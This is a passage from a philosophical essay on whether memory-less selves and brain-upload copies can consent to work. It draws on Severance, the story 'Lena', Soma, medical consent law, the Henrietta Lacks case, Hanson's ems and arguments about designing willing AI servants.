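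Sergeant answers with the case of Carl, a schoolteacher who watched his grandmother die of dementia and told his doctor that he wanted no life-extending care if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash then damages his memory, and he forgets what happened to his grandmother. His doctor reminds him of what he had said, but recognising his family no longer seems so important to him, and he changes his instructions. Although Carl didn't choose to forget, it still seems clear that his doctor should follow the new instructions, because Carl understands the question and this is now his answer. Sergeant adds that few people choose their values from nothing, since most come from parents, schools and the people they happen to meet.

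Carl's case is much like Helly's. As long as Lumon maintains that Helly and Helena are one person, it cannot distinguish the cases by arguing that Carl's decision affects only Carl, whereas Helly's resignation would cost Helena her job.

Copies are an easier case than innies. Acevedo's copy has lost none of the original's values, so if it refuses to work, it has changed its mind in the ordinary way, probably because it has learned what the work is. David Kim's upload did lose memories, but Logorhythms erased them. If forgetting weakened the upload's right to refuse, a company could strengthen its claim to any unwilling worker's labor by damaging his memory.

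The film *Still Alice* contains a recording like Helena's. Alice, a linguistics professor in the early stages of Alzheimer's, makes a video telling her later self to take a fatal dose of sleeping pills. Soon after a cheerful call with her daughter, the later Alice comes across the video and starts to follow its instructions, but she forgets what she is doing when her carer arrives. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, wonder whether the earlier Alice would have done the later one an irreparable wrong if she had taken the pills. The scene is frightening partly because Alice obeys without understanding, whereas Helly understands Helena's video perfectly well and disagrees with it.

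### Agreements that people make in order to be bound

Competent people sometimes arrange for others to override their later wishes. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call a directive with the same purpose a *Ulysses contract*. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she will feel wonderful, refuse her medication and spend her savings. While she is well, she authorises her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time.

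Most such contracts apply once the patient has lost competence, so they are ordinary directives. The harder ones apply earlier, when she is visibly becoming ill but could still pass a test of competence. If doctors may treat her then despite her refusal, her earlier agreement has overridden a competent refusal. Lumon could add that Helena, like this patient, repeatedly returns to her usual state and approves of what happened.

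But the doctors are allowed to act because the patient is becoming ill, and they act for her benefit. When she recovers, she usually remembers enough to judge whether the treatment was worth it, and she can cancel the contract. Helly, by contrast, is not a product of illness. Helena remembers none of Helly's week when she decides to send her back, and the work Helly does there is for Lumon's benefit.

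People can also bind themselves by making a promise. If a man promises to help a friend move house, then changes his mind and stays in bed, he has done wrong. Perhaps Acevedo promised to take part in the experiments as well as consenting to them. In that case his copy, if it is Acevedo, might do wrong by refusing. But a promise can give someone grounds to complain without giving him permission to use force. The friend may not drag the man out of bed and make him help.

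Courts treat work in much the same way. In 1852 an English judge heard the case of Johanna Wagner, an opera singer who had promised to appear at one London theatre and then accepted more money from another. He forbade her to sing at the second theatre but said he had no means of making her sing at the first. Courts in Britain and the United States still generally won't order a worker to do the work she agreed to do, though they may make her pay for breaking the contract. On this approach, a laboratory whose copy refused might be able to recover its money from Acevedo, but it couldn't make the copy carry on.

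Military enlistment is the most difficult case for the innies. A competent adult signs up for several years, regrets it after one, and is not allowed to leave. If he leaves anyway, the army may arrest him. He remains competent, and nobody claims that he still agrees to serve.

People who defend holding a volunteer soldier to his enlistment usually appeal to national defence and to the other soldiers who depend on him, so it is doubtful how much his signature adds to the justification. Many of the states that hold volunteers to their terms also claim the power to conscript people who never signed anything. Some armies also discharge volunteers who become sincere conscientious objectors after enlisting, so even a military agreement can end when a person's convictions change. The comparison might support someone who needed an unwilling copy to stop an epidemic, provided that a legislature had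 approved it and the service had an end date. It gives little support to an employer who wants cheap office work.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that some agreements should not bind at all. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty. Mill reasoned that we let people make their own bargains because we value their liberty, so we have no such reason to enforce a bargain that ends it. He also doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should be irrevocable, though he thought that someone who backs out may owe something to the people who relied on him.

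Lumon would deny that Helena has sold herself, since she gives up only eight hours a day and can resign any evening. This is true if Helena and her self at work are one person, but she can resign only during the hours when she is unaware of wanting to.

### Seven minutes and fifteen seconds

Medical research has the clearest rule in favour of a present refusal. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, says that a subject should be free to end an experiment if he feels unable to continue. Later codes let subjects leave for any reason, so researchers need a volunteer's continued willingness even after he has signed a consent form.

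The first run of Acevedo's copy in "Lena" ended after 7 minutes and 15 seconds, when the copy asked the researchers to stop and they did. They treated the copy as a subject with a right to leave, though they could have argued that Acevedo had agreed to be scanned and run, that the copy was Acevedo, and that he had known the work was experimental.

The right to withdraw protects a copy less than it protects other subjects. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial goes home, but the copy could leave the experiment only by being switched off. The next time anyone started the file, the copy had no memory of having asked to stop, and the researchers could begin again.

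Whether they were entitled to start another copy after one asked to stop depends on which copies that refusal covered. If Acevedo's agreement at the time of the scan covers every copy because every copy is Acevedo, then a copy's refusal covers every copy too, and nobody should have started another without finding out why it refused. If a refusal covers only the copy that made it, it is hard to see how one agreement could cover millions.

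People do not always support the right to withdraw. In an experiment by the philosopher Kevin Tobia, which Earp and colleagues describe, a man joins a study and then has an accident that changes his moral character. He asks the researchers to destroy the data already collected. Participants tended to grant his request if the accident had made him a better person, but not if it had made him worse. Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated the experiment in several countries and included lawyers. The lawyers showed some of the same bias, but they were more likely than other participants to protect the man's right even after he had become worse.

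The lawyers' answer is safer. If the right to leave depended on good character, researchers could keep the subjects they disliked. Such a rule would be especially easy to abuse with a copy, because an angry, uncooperative upload can seem a worse man than the pleasant graduate who was scanned. A copy's data and the copy itself are also the same file.

### When both selves can say no

Helena, the outie, returns every evening and can dispute what Helly, her innie, decided, whereas a patient with dementia usually doesn't recover to dispute her later self's decisions. Helena is also as competent as Helly. Licon asks whose agency governs when the outie insists on something the innie resists.

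Unlike Helly, Helena can claim that she was there first. Rutenkröger makes a similar argument for Margo. Even if dementia creates a new person, the Margo who signed the directive owned her body because she lived in it first, so Rutenkröger thinks her directive should keep its authority over whoever comes later. This is a reasonable argument about who may decide on surgery, but a weaker one about who must work at a desk. Buchanan and his co-author Dan Brock, whom Rutenkröger cites, also think that others may override this sort of ownership to prevent an important harm. Helly's attempt to hang herself is evidence of such a harm.

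Wijsbek and Nys draw a more useful distinction. They hold that a doctor who treats a patient against her will always violates her autonomy, but a doctor who declines to perform euthanasia does not, because nobody has a right to be killed. A refusal needs less justification than a demand because it only requires other people to leave someone alone. Helly is refusing when she says she won't work, while Helena is making a demand when she insists that Helly work, and Lumon has to lock the doors to meet it.

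This leads to much the same result as Adler's rule about switching: either self can stop the work, but both must agree to continue it. Some joint bank accounts similarly require both holders to approve any spending. Under this rule, Helly's and Dylan's resignations would have taken effect immediately.

The same rule leaves Mark's innie very vulnerable. If his outie stays home one Monday, the outie is also only refusing to do something, but the innie may never wake up again. The innie can't prevent this by refusing, because he wants more of the outie's time. A right to refuse protects innies who want to leave, but those who want to stay need a different right, perhaps like that of a tenant who can't be evicted without notice and somewhere else to go.

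Lumon could still argue that Helly is refusing only because she doesn't know what Helena knows, and that she would agree if she did. It could test this by telling Helly who she is, what the job pays for and why she took it, giving her a few weeks to think, and asking again, as Carl's doctor did. If she then agreed, Lumon would no longer need the earlier agreement. If she still refused, the company could not blame missing information. The same test would work for a copy, provided its operators told it the real date and did not restart it whenever it refused.

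Rejoining the two sets of memories might be a better test, since one person would then remember both signing the form and doing the work. If Mark's innie is right that little of him would be left, that person would think mostly like the outie, but they would at least know what the days at Lumon had been like. Petey, once he had both sets of memories, used what he knew to warn Mark about the company.

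## Did the original know enough, and how far did the permission reach?

Lumon could say that Helly refuses only because she knows too little, but Miguel Acevedo may have agreed to be scanned because he knew too little. Researchers scanned him in 2031, before anyone understood the dangers. His was the first scan that worked, so nobody could show him what had happened to earlier volunteers.

That alone doesn't invalidate his consent. The first people to take a new drug also accept risks that nobody can describe yet, and we usually think that's acceptable. But everybody in 2031 knew that computer files can be copied, so the researchers could have warned him that his mind might run many times, in places he would never see, after his death.

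Acevedo's ignorance later made his copy more useful. In "Lena", most scans of other adults wake up confused and soon panic, but Acevedo's copy wakes up cheerful. It is easy to put to work because Acevedo did not know what to be afraid of when he was scanned. An operator who cites Acevedo's willingness is relying on something that better information might have removed.

### The coin toss

The crew in *Soma* knew more than Acevedo, since Catherine told them that their copies would live on the ARK. Jenelle Salisbury, writing on the Blog of the APA as a philosophy graduate student, thinks they still did not understand what they had agreed to. When Simon needs a password that a dead colleague of Catherine's knew, he and Catherine start the man's scan to ask him. A scan panics if it wakes up anywhere but the room where Catherine made it, so they restart him several times, adjusting the scenery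 and the wording, until he believes that scanning has just finished and chats with Catherine as if nothing had happened.

Salisbury infers that the crew knew they would be copied, but had pictured only getting up from the chair while the copies existed somewhere else. They had not realised that they might wake up any number of times, and that each time would feel just like getting up from the chair.

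Simon makes a different mistake, which Catherine encourages by describing copying as a coin toss in which he either stays in his old body or, if he is lucky, wakes up in the new place. According to a feature from Tampere University, this description is false, and Catherine knows this but uses it to keep Simon going until they can launch the ARK.

Simon's memories make the mistake easy. He remembers two scans, and each time he woke up somewhere new, so as far as he can tell he has won the coin toss twice. But any copy would remember winning every toss, because those who stayed behind have separate memories. Simon still expects to reach the ARK even after hearing the previous Simon talking in the old body, so it isn't enough to tell someone what a scan does.

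After the launch, Catherine tells Simon that they lost the coin toss. Salisbury argues that there was no toss, because the Simon who existed before the scan was equally both of the later Simons. She also thinks it would be irrational for the Simon on the sea floor to wish he had been the other one, since a swap would leave somebody in his position. She may be right about the wish, but he can still complain that Catherine let him think he might escape when a Simon was certain to remain in that seat.

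### One original and nine workers

Suppose a company offers a man two contracts for filing work. Under the first, he draws one of ten tickets. Nine commit him to ten years of filing, and the tenth lets him go home. Under the second, the company scans him, sends him home and runs nine copies of him, each of which files for ten years.

The two contracts lead to different amounts of filing, though both could be described as a nine in ten chance of ending up at a desk. Under the first, at most one person files, for at most ten years, and there is a one in ten chance that nobody files at all. Under the second, nine minds are certain to file, for a total of ninety years.

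The pay differs too. If the fee is a million dollars, the man who draws a bad ticket at least has the money waiting for him. Under the second contract, the man at home has the money and the nine who did the filing have none.

When the man signed, he could have known exactly what would happen to all ten men. A defender of the coin toss could reply that there is still some real uncertainty. Suppose all ten wake in identical rooms, and the company hasn't yet told any of them which one he is. Each could reasonably think he has a one in ten chance of being the man who goes home. This uncertainty begins only after the scan, and it concerns which of the ten he is.

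Someone who says "I'll take my chances" has agreed to the first contract, even if the form in front of him describes the second. A man who feels sure that *he* will be the one who goes home understands the second contract no better, and he has less reason to read it carefully. To find out whether he accepts it, the company would have to ask whether he agrees to nine minds waking up, each remembering this conversation, and starting to file.

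If the copies are other people, he may have no authority to answer for them. If they all share his past, as Lewis thinks, ten people are giving a single answer. In either case he needs to know how many workers there will be, and the description "a chance of waking up at work" omits the number.

### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

Even a person who knows all the numbers cannot know what it is like to wake up as a file. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices are unavoidably like this. Nobody knows what it is like to have a child, or to hear after a life of deafness, until it happens to them, and the experience may also change what they care about. Paul pointed out that this is a problem for informed consent. A patient is supposed to judge how much she would like or dislike each possible outcome and choose accordingly. She cannot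 do this if she cannot tell what an outcome would be like for her, and Paul asked what her "informed" consent is then supposed to achieve.

Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that consent can serve its purposes without such imagining. One purpose is to protect people from assault and exploitation, and a patient can refuse a dangerous operation without knowing how its results would feel. Another is to let people run their own lives, and explorers such as Columbus chose to set out even though they could not imagine what they would find. A person needs a reasonable grasp of the facts and likely consequences, which she can get from statistics and other people's reports.

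This seems right about surgery, and it means that Acevedo's consent doesn't fail just because no human being had ever been a computer file. The important things he didn't know were ordinary. He could easily have understood, and disliked, the idea that strangers would use the file for industrial work and lie to it about the date.

Hummel's reply helps less with what happens after the scan, because Columbus went on the voyage himself. Paul advises people facing such choices to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, but the Acevedo who went home never discovered what it was like to be the copy. Unless the copy was also Acevedo, he was choosing a transformation for another mind.

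Hummel discusses choosing for somebody else through the case of hearing parents who must decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. He thinks they may rely on their own values, partly because a small child has no settled values to override, but that they should defer to the child's apparent wishes if those turn out to differ. That reason doesn't apply to a copy, which has an adult's values from the moment it wakes up. Even Helly had views of her own on her first morning.

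### Henrietta Lacks

Suppose Acevedo had known everything about the research his laboratory was planning. He would still have agreed only to research.

The best-known real case of people going far beyond the permission they had is that of Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five treated for cervical cancer at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1951. While she lay sedated for her first radium treatment, her surgeon cut out two small samples, one from the tumour and one from healthy tissue, and sent them to George Gey, who ran the hospital's tissue laboratory. The tumour cells kept multiplying and became HeLa, the first human cell line to survive indefinitely outside a body. According to Arizona State University's *Henrietta Lacks (1920–1951)*, the only form the hospital had her sign was an "Operation Permit", which allowed whatever procedures and anaesthetic her surgery required but did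 not mention research.

She died that October. Gey wanted more samples, and the law required her family's permission to take them. Her husband agreed to an autopsy only after doctors told him that tests might produce useful information about his children's health. The family did not learn about the cell line until the 1970s.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Upholding the Highest Bioethical Standards* says that taking the cells was acceptable and legal by the standards of the 1950s, but acknowledges that it would require consent today. Under a 2013 agreement with the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, scientists need permission to use Lacks's genetic sequence, and two of her relatives sit on the committee that decides. Her estate has also sued companies that profited from the cells, settling with Thermo Fisher in 2023 and with Novartis in February 2026.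 Brittain (2026) reported in March that the estate had also settled with the drugmaker Viatris, after seeking the company's profits and an order to stop it using the cells without the estate's permission. The terms are confidential. Seeger Weiss, a law firm that represents the estate, lists a case against a fourth company, Ultragenyx, as still active. The three settlements did not establish who was right, so they leave open how far a company's duties extend when someone else took the cells decades earlier.

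Lacks's permit covered surgery for her treatment, but the hospital also used the operation to take tissue for another purpose. Simon's scan was also made for his treatment and later used for something else, as a template for artificial intelligence, though he had at least agreed to its storage for research.

But HeLa cells do not feel anything, so the people with a grievance are Lacks and her family, and control and money are sensible remedies for them. These remedies are poorly suited to a copy that can feel. If the courts in "Lena" had given Acevedo the rights that the Lacks estate wanted from Viatris, he could have stopped the industrial use of his file, or allowed it and collected the profits, in which case the copies would have done the same work for a different owner.

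### A photograph and a tissue bank

In 1972 Lena Forsén, a Swedish model, posed for the picture that gave "Lena" its title, and *Playboy* paid her for it. Some months later, according to Gizmodo, engineers working on image processing at the University of Southern California scanned part of the picture, and it became a standard test image for the field. Forsén also posed for Kodak, whose technicians used pictures of models to adjust the colours in their prints. So she was willing to be a test image when a company asked and hired her, but the engineers used her picture without asking or hiring her.

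For many years she seemed not to mind, and in 1997 she was a guest at an imaging conference. But in 2019 she said she had retired from modelling long ago and it was time she "retired from tech, too". In April 2024 the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional body whose journals had often published the picture, stopped accepting it in new papers.

Forsén's request worked about as well as such a request can. A publisher changed its rules for her sake, although it can't remove the picture from decades of old papers or from other people's computers. Acevedo wanted the same thing and needed it far more, because people who keep using Forsén's photograph ignore her wishes but do nothing to the woman in the picture.

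Tissue banks have tried to solve the problem of scope by asking for *broad consent*, an agreement to store a sample and use it in studies that nobody has designed yet. The University of Washington Magazine described a plan to ask hospital patients about this when they check in. In the United States, the federal rules that took full effect in 2019 let researchers rely on broad consent for identifiable samples, with conditions. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. Normally it must also tell donors that they won't hear about particular studies, some of which they might have refused. If someone says no, an ethics board cannot waive consent to let researchers use the sample anyway.

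Acevedo may have given broad consent to research, but that would not have covered office work, because no reasonable person who signs up for unspecified brain research expects their copies to do it. An operator could not fix this by calling the work a study of how well copies file documents, because a study ends when the researchers have their answer, while Acevedo's copies keep working for as long as their work is useful.

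The rules also contain a large exception that often lets researchers use a sample without consent once they have removed whatever identifies the donor. That would not work for a brain scan, because the scan would include the donor's memory of their own name.

A company could avoid all these difficulties of scope by writing "research, industrial labour and any other purpose" on the form, but the wider the permission to use a mind, the less the person signing can know about what that mind will go through. Broad consent is tolerable in tissue banks because donors risk little more than their privacy and the sample cannot be harmed.

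### Refusing to be copied

Even if an original cannot agree to a copy's working life, he may still be able to forbid making the copy, because only agreeing exposes a new mind to whatever follows.

The WAU's thefts in *Soma* show why the refusal should count. The secret scan of Carl Semken apparently did him no lasting physical harm. But the WAU took all his memories, including what other people had told him in confidence, and used them to make someone who would think of Semken's family as his own. Semken had a strong claim to be asked first, even if the copy turned out to be a different person who enjoyed being a robot.

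This veto plausibly covers starting a stored scan as well as making one. So even if Acevedo had no right to have the running copies deleted, he could still insist that nobody start the file again, and people could have complied without harming anyone. And if the running copies are also Acevedo, each of them has the veto as much as he does, including the one that asked to stop after seven minutes.

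A veto is only useful while others have to respect it. Salisbury advises everyone, except perhaps the last human alive, not to be scanned, because they can never know what will happen to the data. Acevedo's case supports her advice. He could have prevented every use of the file by refusing to be scanned in 2031, but afterwards he tried for years to control it and failed.

### Consent to a digital duplicate

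Philosophers have begun to write rules for a milder kind of copying that already exists. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024) use the term *digital duplicates* for partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people, such as a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, quote the principle they propose and apply it to recreations of Holocaust survivors. On this principle, making and using a duplicate is permissible if:

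- there is informed consent to its creation and its ongoing use;
- it does at least some minimal good;
- the people who deal with it know what it is;
- its makers take suitable steps against harm;
- the situation does not call for the real person.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh see several difficulties with the first condition. They ask whether a person can take back consent, whether relatives may give it for the dead, and whether being duplicated, like being enslaved, might be something nobody can truly consent to. Another problem is how close a likeness has to be before anyone needs permission. In 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson declined to lend her voice to ChatGPT, OpenAI released a voice that many people thought was very like hers. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded it. The case in *Pantheon* is harder, because a programmer builds a digital mind from what remains of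 David and Laurie, and it resembles both of them without being a copy of either.

For a chatbot, it makes sense to ask the person it imitates, because it might embarrass or misrepresent her, and the program itself cannot be harmed. If the duplicate can suffer, her consent is still needed, for the reasons that support a veto, but it no longer covers everyone the arrangement could wrong. The other conditions then look too weak as well. A minimal good might justify a chatbot that attends dull meetings, but it could hardly justify making a conscious being attend them forever. The openness requirement protects third parties who talk to the duplicate, so operators who told their customers the truth would satisfy it even if they lied to Acevedo's copy about the date. Danaher and Nyholm could reply that the required steps against harm must cover harm to the duplicate. That would be a natural reading,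 but most of the protection would then come from this one condition, and very little from the original's consent.

### What a better form would change

Suppose the laboratory in New Mexico had told Acevedo that the file might run millions of times, that other people would own it one day, that courts might not help him, and that none of the rewards would reach the copies. He might have refused. If he had agreed, nobody could say that he had been careless or that the laboratory had tricked him.

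Fuller disclosure would also have warned the copies, because they all remember what Acevedo heard before the scan, though nothing he heard later. If he had been warned on the morning of 1 August 2031, every copy would have woken up knowing that the year might not be 2031 and that the friendly person asking for help might be lying. The copies would then have been much harder to use. That is a good reason to require such warnings, and it also suggests why a company might prefer to omit them.

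Nobody in 2031 knew who would hold the file in 2060, so no warning could have made the future predictable. A warning also could not have given Acevedo authority over the copies if they are other people.

In Severance, informing the original does not inform the self who does the work. Helena belonged to the family that owned Lumon and could have learned anything she liked about the severed floor. Even if she had studied it for a year before the operation, Helly would still have woken up on the table remembering none of it, just as she could not remember the colour of her mother's eyes.

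## Does the copy's own willingness count as consent?

An operator could avoid the argument about Acevedo's signature by asking the copy. The copy can agree for itself if it is a new person, or renew the earlier agreement if it is Acevedo. In "Lena" it usually agrees, so readily that operators can skip the procedures they use to make other scans cooperate.

### A date in the spring of 2033

The copy's answer depends on what the operators tell it. The operators have found by trial and error that it cooperates best if they say the date is in the second quarter of 2033. The copy then believes it is in the busy early years of brain emulation, when a neurology graduate would be glad to help. If they say 2031 or 2032, it notices that its surroundings are too good for the technology of the time. If they give a date in the 2040s or later, it asks difficult questions about what has happened in the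 world, and a date after 2100 may alarm it. They also tell it that the original Acevedo is alive.

A lie does not always invalidate consent. If a hairdresser lies about his age, his customer has still consented to the haircut, because she would have agreed anyway. The operators can't say the same about lying to the copy about the date. They chose to tell it that the year is 2033 because they get less work from a copy that knows the real date.

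When given menial jobs, the copy does them very well for 200 to 300 subjective hours, or up to twelve and a half days as the copy experiences them. Then the quality drops, and within about another hundred hours the copy revolts. The revolt doesn't prove that its initial consent was worthless. People who take summer jobs in a cannery often mean it when they accept and hate the place by the second week, although they, unlike the copy, can then quit.

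### Starting again from the scan

When a copy revolts, the operator can delete it and start another from the same scan, and the new copy agrees as readily as the last one did at first.

If all the workers at a cannery quit in their second week, they would warn their friends, and the manager would have to raise the pay or slow down the line. A copy's refusal has no such effect, because the next copy never hears about it.

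After thousands of runs, however, the operator knows roughly when the copy will want to stop, and the copy does not. Suppose a surgeon knew that every previous patient had regretted an operation within two weeks, but didn't tell the next one. That patient's consent would not be informed, even if everything the surgeon did tell her was true. Similarly, an operator who told the copy the correct date and described the work honestly would still be hiding what the copy had thought of the work in every earlier run.

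Restarting also lets an operator keep rewording a request until the copy agrees. Suppose the copy would accept only one in ten of the ways he might word it. If he tries twenty, restarting the copy each time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The copy would not remember its earlier refusals, whereas a person normally would, and might wonder why people kept asking. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) suggested that someone might go further and change what uploads value, by combining drugs or even torture with repeated runs from the same starting point. He did not recommend this, but he expected that somebody would do it if it worked.

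In *Soma*, Simon and Catherine keep restarting a copy of a dead colleague until he agrees to give them a password. Jenelle Salisbury, on the Blog of the APA, compares talking to him to hearing "the broken record of a person's life". When he agrees, he doesn't know that earlier runs of him panicked.

Catherine wanted the password for the ARK, where a copy of him was meant to live. If she had explained this while he was alive, he might well have approved and told her at once. But that is a guess, and the copy understood its situation better in the runs where it panicked than in the one where it answered.

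### What happens if it says no

Even a fully informed copy would need some alternative to saying yes for its consent to count. A cancer patient can validly consent to chemotherapy even though the alternative is death, but her doctor did not give her cancer. An operator starts the copy and decides what happens if it refuses. If he will delete it unless it works, he is threatening to kill someone who could otherwise go on living.

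The operator can hardly treat the copy's survival as a favour it has to earn, because he created it where only he can keep it running. He might reply that computers cost money and that he is only declining to pay for more time, but a father who stopped feeding his son because the boy wouldn't work could make the same argument about the cost of food.

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, some of which free workers sell to an employer for a while. He argues that free workers differ from slaves mainly in how easily they can change jobs. This is a useful measure of how free a worker is. Acevedo's copy cannot change jobs at all, and it cannot find out what other work there is.

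### Minds that agree before copying

Copies get much better terms in the economy that Hanson (2016) imagines in *The Age of Em*. Brain emulations, which he calls "ems", do most of the world's work and can copy themselves at any time. When an em with an established job receives an offer to create a copy for a new role, it can ask what the job is, where the copy will live and who its friends will be. It should agree only if it is willing to take any of the roles that will exist afterwards, including the new one. Each resulting em then learns which role it has.

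Unlike Acevedo in 2031, every copy made this way remembers agreeing to its job a moment earlier, knows what copying is like because it has probably done it before, and can watch older copies in the same job to see how its life is likely to go.

In Hanson's economy, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of the workday and that retire or end by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Ems think of a spur that ends as a part of themselves "they choose not to remember", rather than as someone who has died. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared such an ending to forgetting a party because you were too drunk.

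Ems feel this way partly because of selection. Hanson's example in the essay is an uploaded contract lawyer who will agree to a copy as long as the copy would find its life worth living, perhaps even if it starts out owing the price of its own computer. If a few lawyers think like this, they keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest wage any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of one woman. Minds that hate being copied or the thought of ending leave fewer successors, so most of the population soon descends from the few who accepted the terms, and accepts them too.

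Selection of this kind need not make consent worse. Recruiters for Antarctic research stations look for people who don't mind spending a dark winter with the same few colleagues. These people's consent is, if anything, more reliable than most people's, because the job suits them. If an em doesn't care whether it ends at five o'clock, it is hard to say whose interests an objection would protect.

But by five o'clock a spur has lived through a day that the em who agreed to make it has not. It may want to finish an idea it had that day, or just to see tomorrow. The selection Hanson describes makes such a change of mind rare, but that doesn't explain why the morning's agreement should settle the matter for a spur that does change its mind. By his figures, the cost of running an em falls roughly in proportion to its speed, so a spur that wanted to live could retire to a slow computer for very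 little money.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson's picture is far too pleasant. On Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy "humble workaholics" content to serve without complaint. In his newsletter, Bet On It, he argues that humans will at first choose whose brains to copy and control the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Unless law or morality stops them, they can copy docile people and enslave the copies. They could also find out what a worker is capable of by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel.

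Hanson replies that the first ems will be successful professionals who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery and do not expect to become slaves. He also thinks that complex jobs need motivated workers, and that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. Yet he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job. "Lena" is close to that case, and the 1994 essay warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of them in forced labour. Hanson's ems are safe mainly because enslaving them would seldom be profitable, so they would have little protection in any line of work where it was.

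### Servants who want to serve

Caplan's employers would look for willing minds, but a manufacturer might be able to build them. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve people. He thinks creating them doesn't wrong them if they enjoy the work and would still want to do it after careful reflection. A robot that likes washing dishes would be in much the same position as a person who likes it.

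In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss a cow from a Douglas Adams comic novel. The cow recommends its own rump to restaurant diners and takes offence when one of them, Arthur, asks for a salad. Arthur's friends say that eating this cow is better than eating an ordinary one because this one consents. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They argue that its makers gave it a mind equal to the diners' but left it unable to see that its life is worth more than their dinner. They also doubt that it can consent, since it never had a real chance to want anything else.

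In another example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, two conscious spacecraft dive into the Sun to collect data. Both reason in the same way and are ecstatic about the dive. Engineers installed the desire to make it in Sun Probe, which sets off with its first thought. Second Probe grew up with robot parents, went to school and eventually chose to become a solar scientist. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's decision is more fully its own, but they find Sun Probe a hard case and see something fitting in a machine that does what every part of it is for.

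When it first wakes up, Acevedo's copy is like Second Probe. Nobody installed its curiosity, which came from an ordinary childhood and education. But Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that a mind like ours should have time to explore its values and perhaps change them. The copy gets a couple of weeks, and when it changes its mind, the operators delete it and go back to the version from before the change.

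In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) imagines AI servants that are happy, do nothing immoral and could leave at any time, but never will because all they want is to serve. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, partly because all their desires derive from someone else's. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room, much like the wife in Thomas Hill's example, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see.

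Bales's other reason concerns where the desires come from. He uses Alfred Mele's story of Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, who is more relaxed. The dean has Beth hypnotised until her mind resembles Ann's. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann seems to be running her own life. Bales thinks creators show disrespect similar to the dean's when they give someone desires in order to have a servant.

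If he is right, the freedom to leave is not enough to make a servant's consent count, because the manufacturer has made sure the servant will never want to leave.

This is less damaging to Hanson's ems than it may seem. Bales doesn't think the same problem arises with breeding labradors, which people bred to enjoy fetching things but which have plenty of desires of their own. Ems work very hard, but they also have wishes beyond serving. They have friends and careers, and they tend to be married and religious.

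It is harder to say whether choosing a docile person's scan is like hypnotising Beth. The operator did nothing to make the man docile. Yet if there are a million copies of him, each one exists because he doesn't complain. The more options an operator has, the more his choice resembles design. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford a backup every five minutes, so an employer with access to the backups could choose the moment when a worker felt most obliging and start every copy from there.

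*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Cam, whose willingness to work is easier to trust. Cam has cleaned up the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s. He likes the job, talks to professors about ideas and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel would not object to a robot that chose such a life for similar reasons, but he adds that such a robot would quit if conditions became bad.

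In "Lena", the scans that companies make for industrial work stay docile for thousands of hours, and operators regard Acevedo's early revolt as a defect. On Schwitzgebel's view, the revolt is a good sign, because a mind that rebels against bad treatment can appreciate its own worth. If an operator had told a copy capable of revolt the truth, its agreement on the first day would be better evidence that the work was acceptable than agreement from a scan that would put up with anything.

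Bales asks only whether people should create willing servants, so his argument doesn't settle what to do with one that already exists. Sending the cow back to its pasture would save its life, but forbidding a robot to wash dishes, when it wants nothing else, might only make it unhappy. Chomanski, another philosopher, thinks creating such servants may well be immoral, but that criminal law should allow it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. Bales admits he may be wrong to expect other minds to need the sort of autonomy humans do.

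### Terms on which a copy could agree

Nobody designed the wishes of Acevedo's copy, so its willingness might count as consent if it were offered better terms. The operator would have to tell it the real date, what the work is, and how many other copies are doing it. The operator should also tell it that Acevedo is dead and that he wanted every copy deleted. The best source on the job would be a copy that had just left it, so each copy could record a message on its last day, and the operator would have to play it unedited to the next copy.

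A copy that refuses would also need somewhere to go. If slow retirement is as cheap as Hanson thinks, the operator could set aside the money for it before starting the scan. Having to support every copy that refused would also discourage him from rewording the request until one agreed. If only the twentieth version succeeded, he would have nineteen retired copies to support.

Someone other than the operator would have to keep the record of refusals. A few refusals need not stop the operator from asking another copy, since people take jobs that others have left, and the next copy might want to see for itself. But if a hundred well-informed copies had quit within two weeks, the operator would have no good reason to wake another and ask. This is true even if every copy is a separate person who can speak only for itself, because the copies start with the same mind, and what a hundred of them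 came to think is excellent evidence of what the next one will come to think.

A copy can only consent once it is running, so its consent still comes too late to license starting it. Hanson's ems avoid this problem by agreeing before they copy themselves, but Acevedo never agreed to have a copy of himself wake up in a warehouse. Consent is simpler for copies that are already running, because their operators could tell them the date and ask whether they want to continue.
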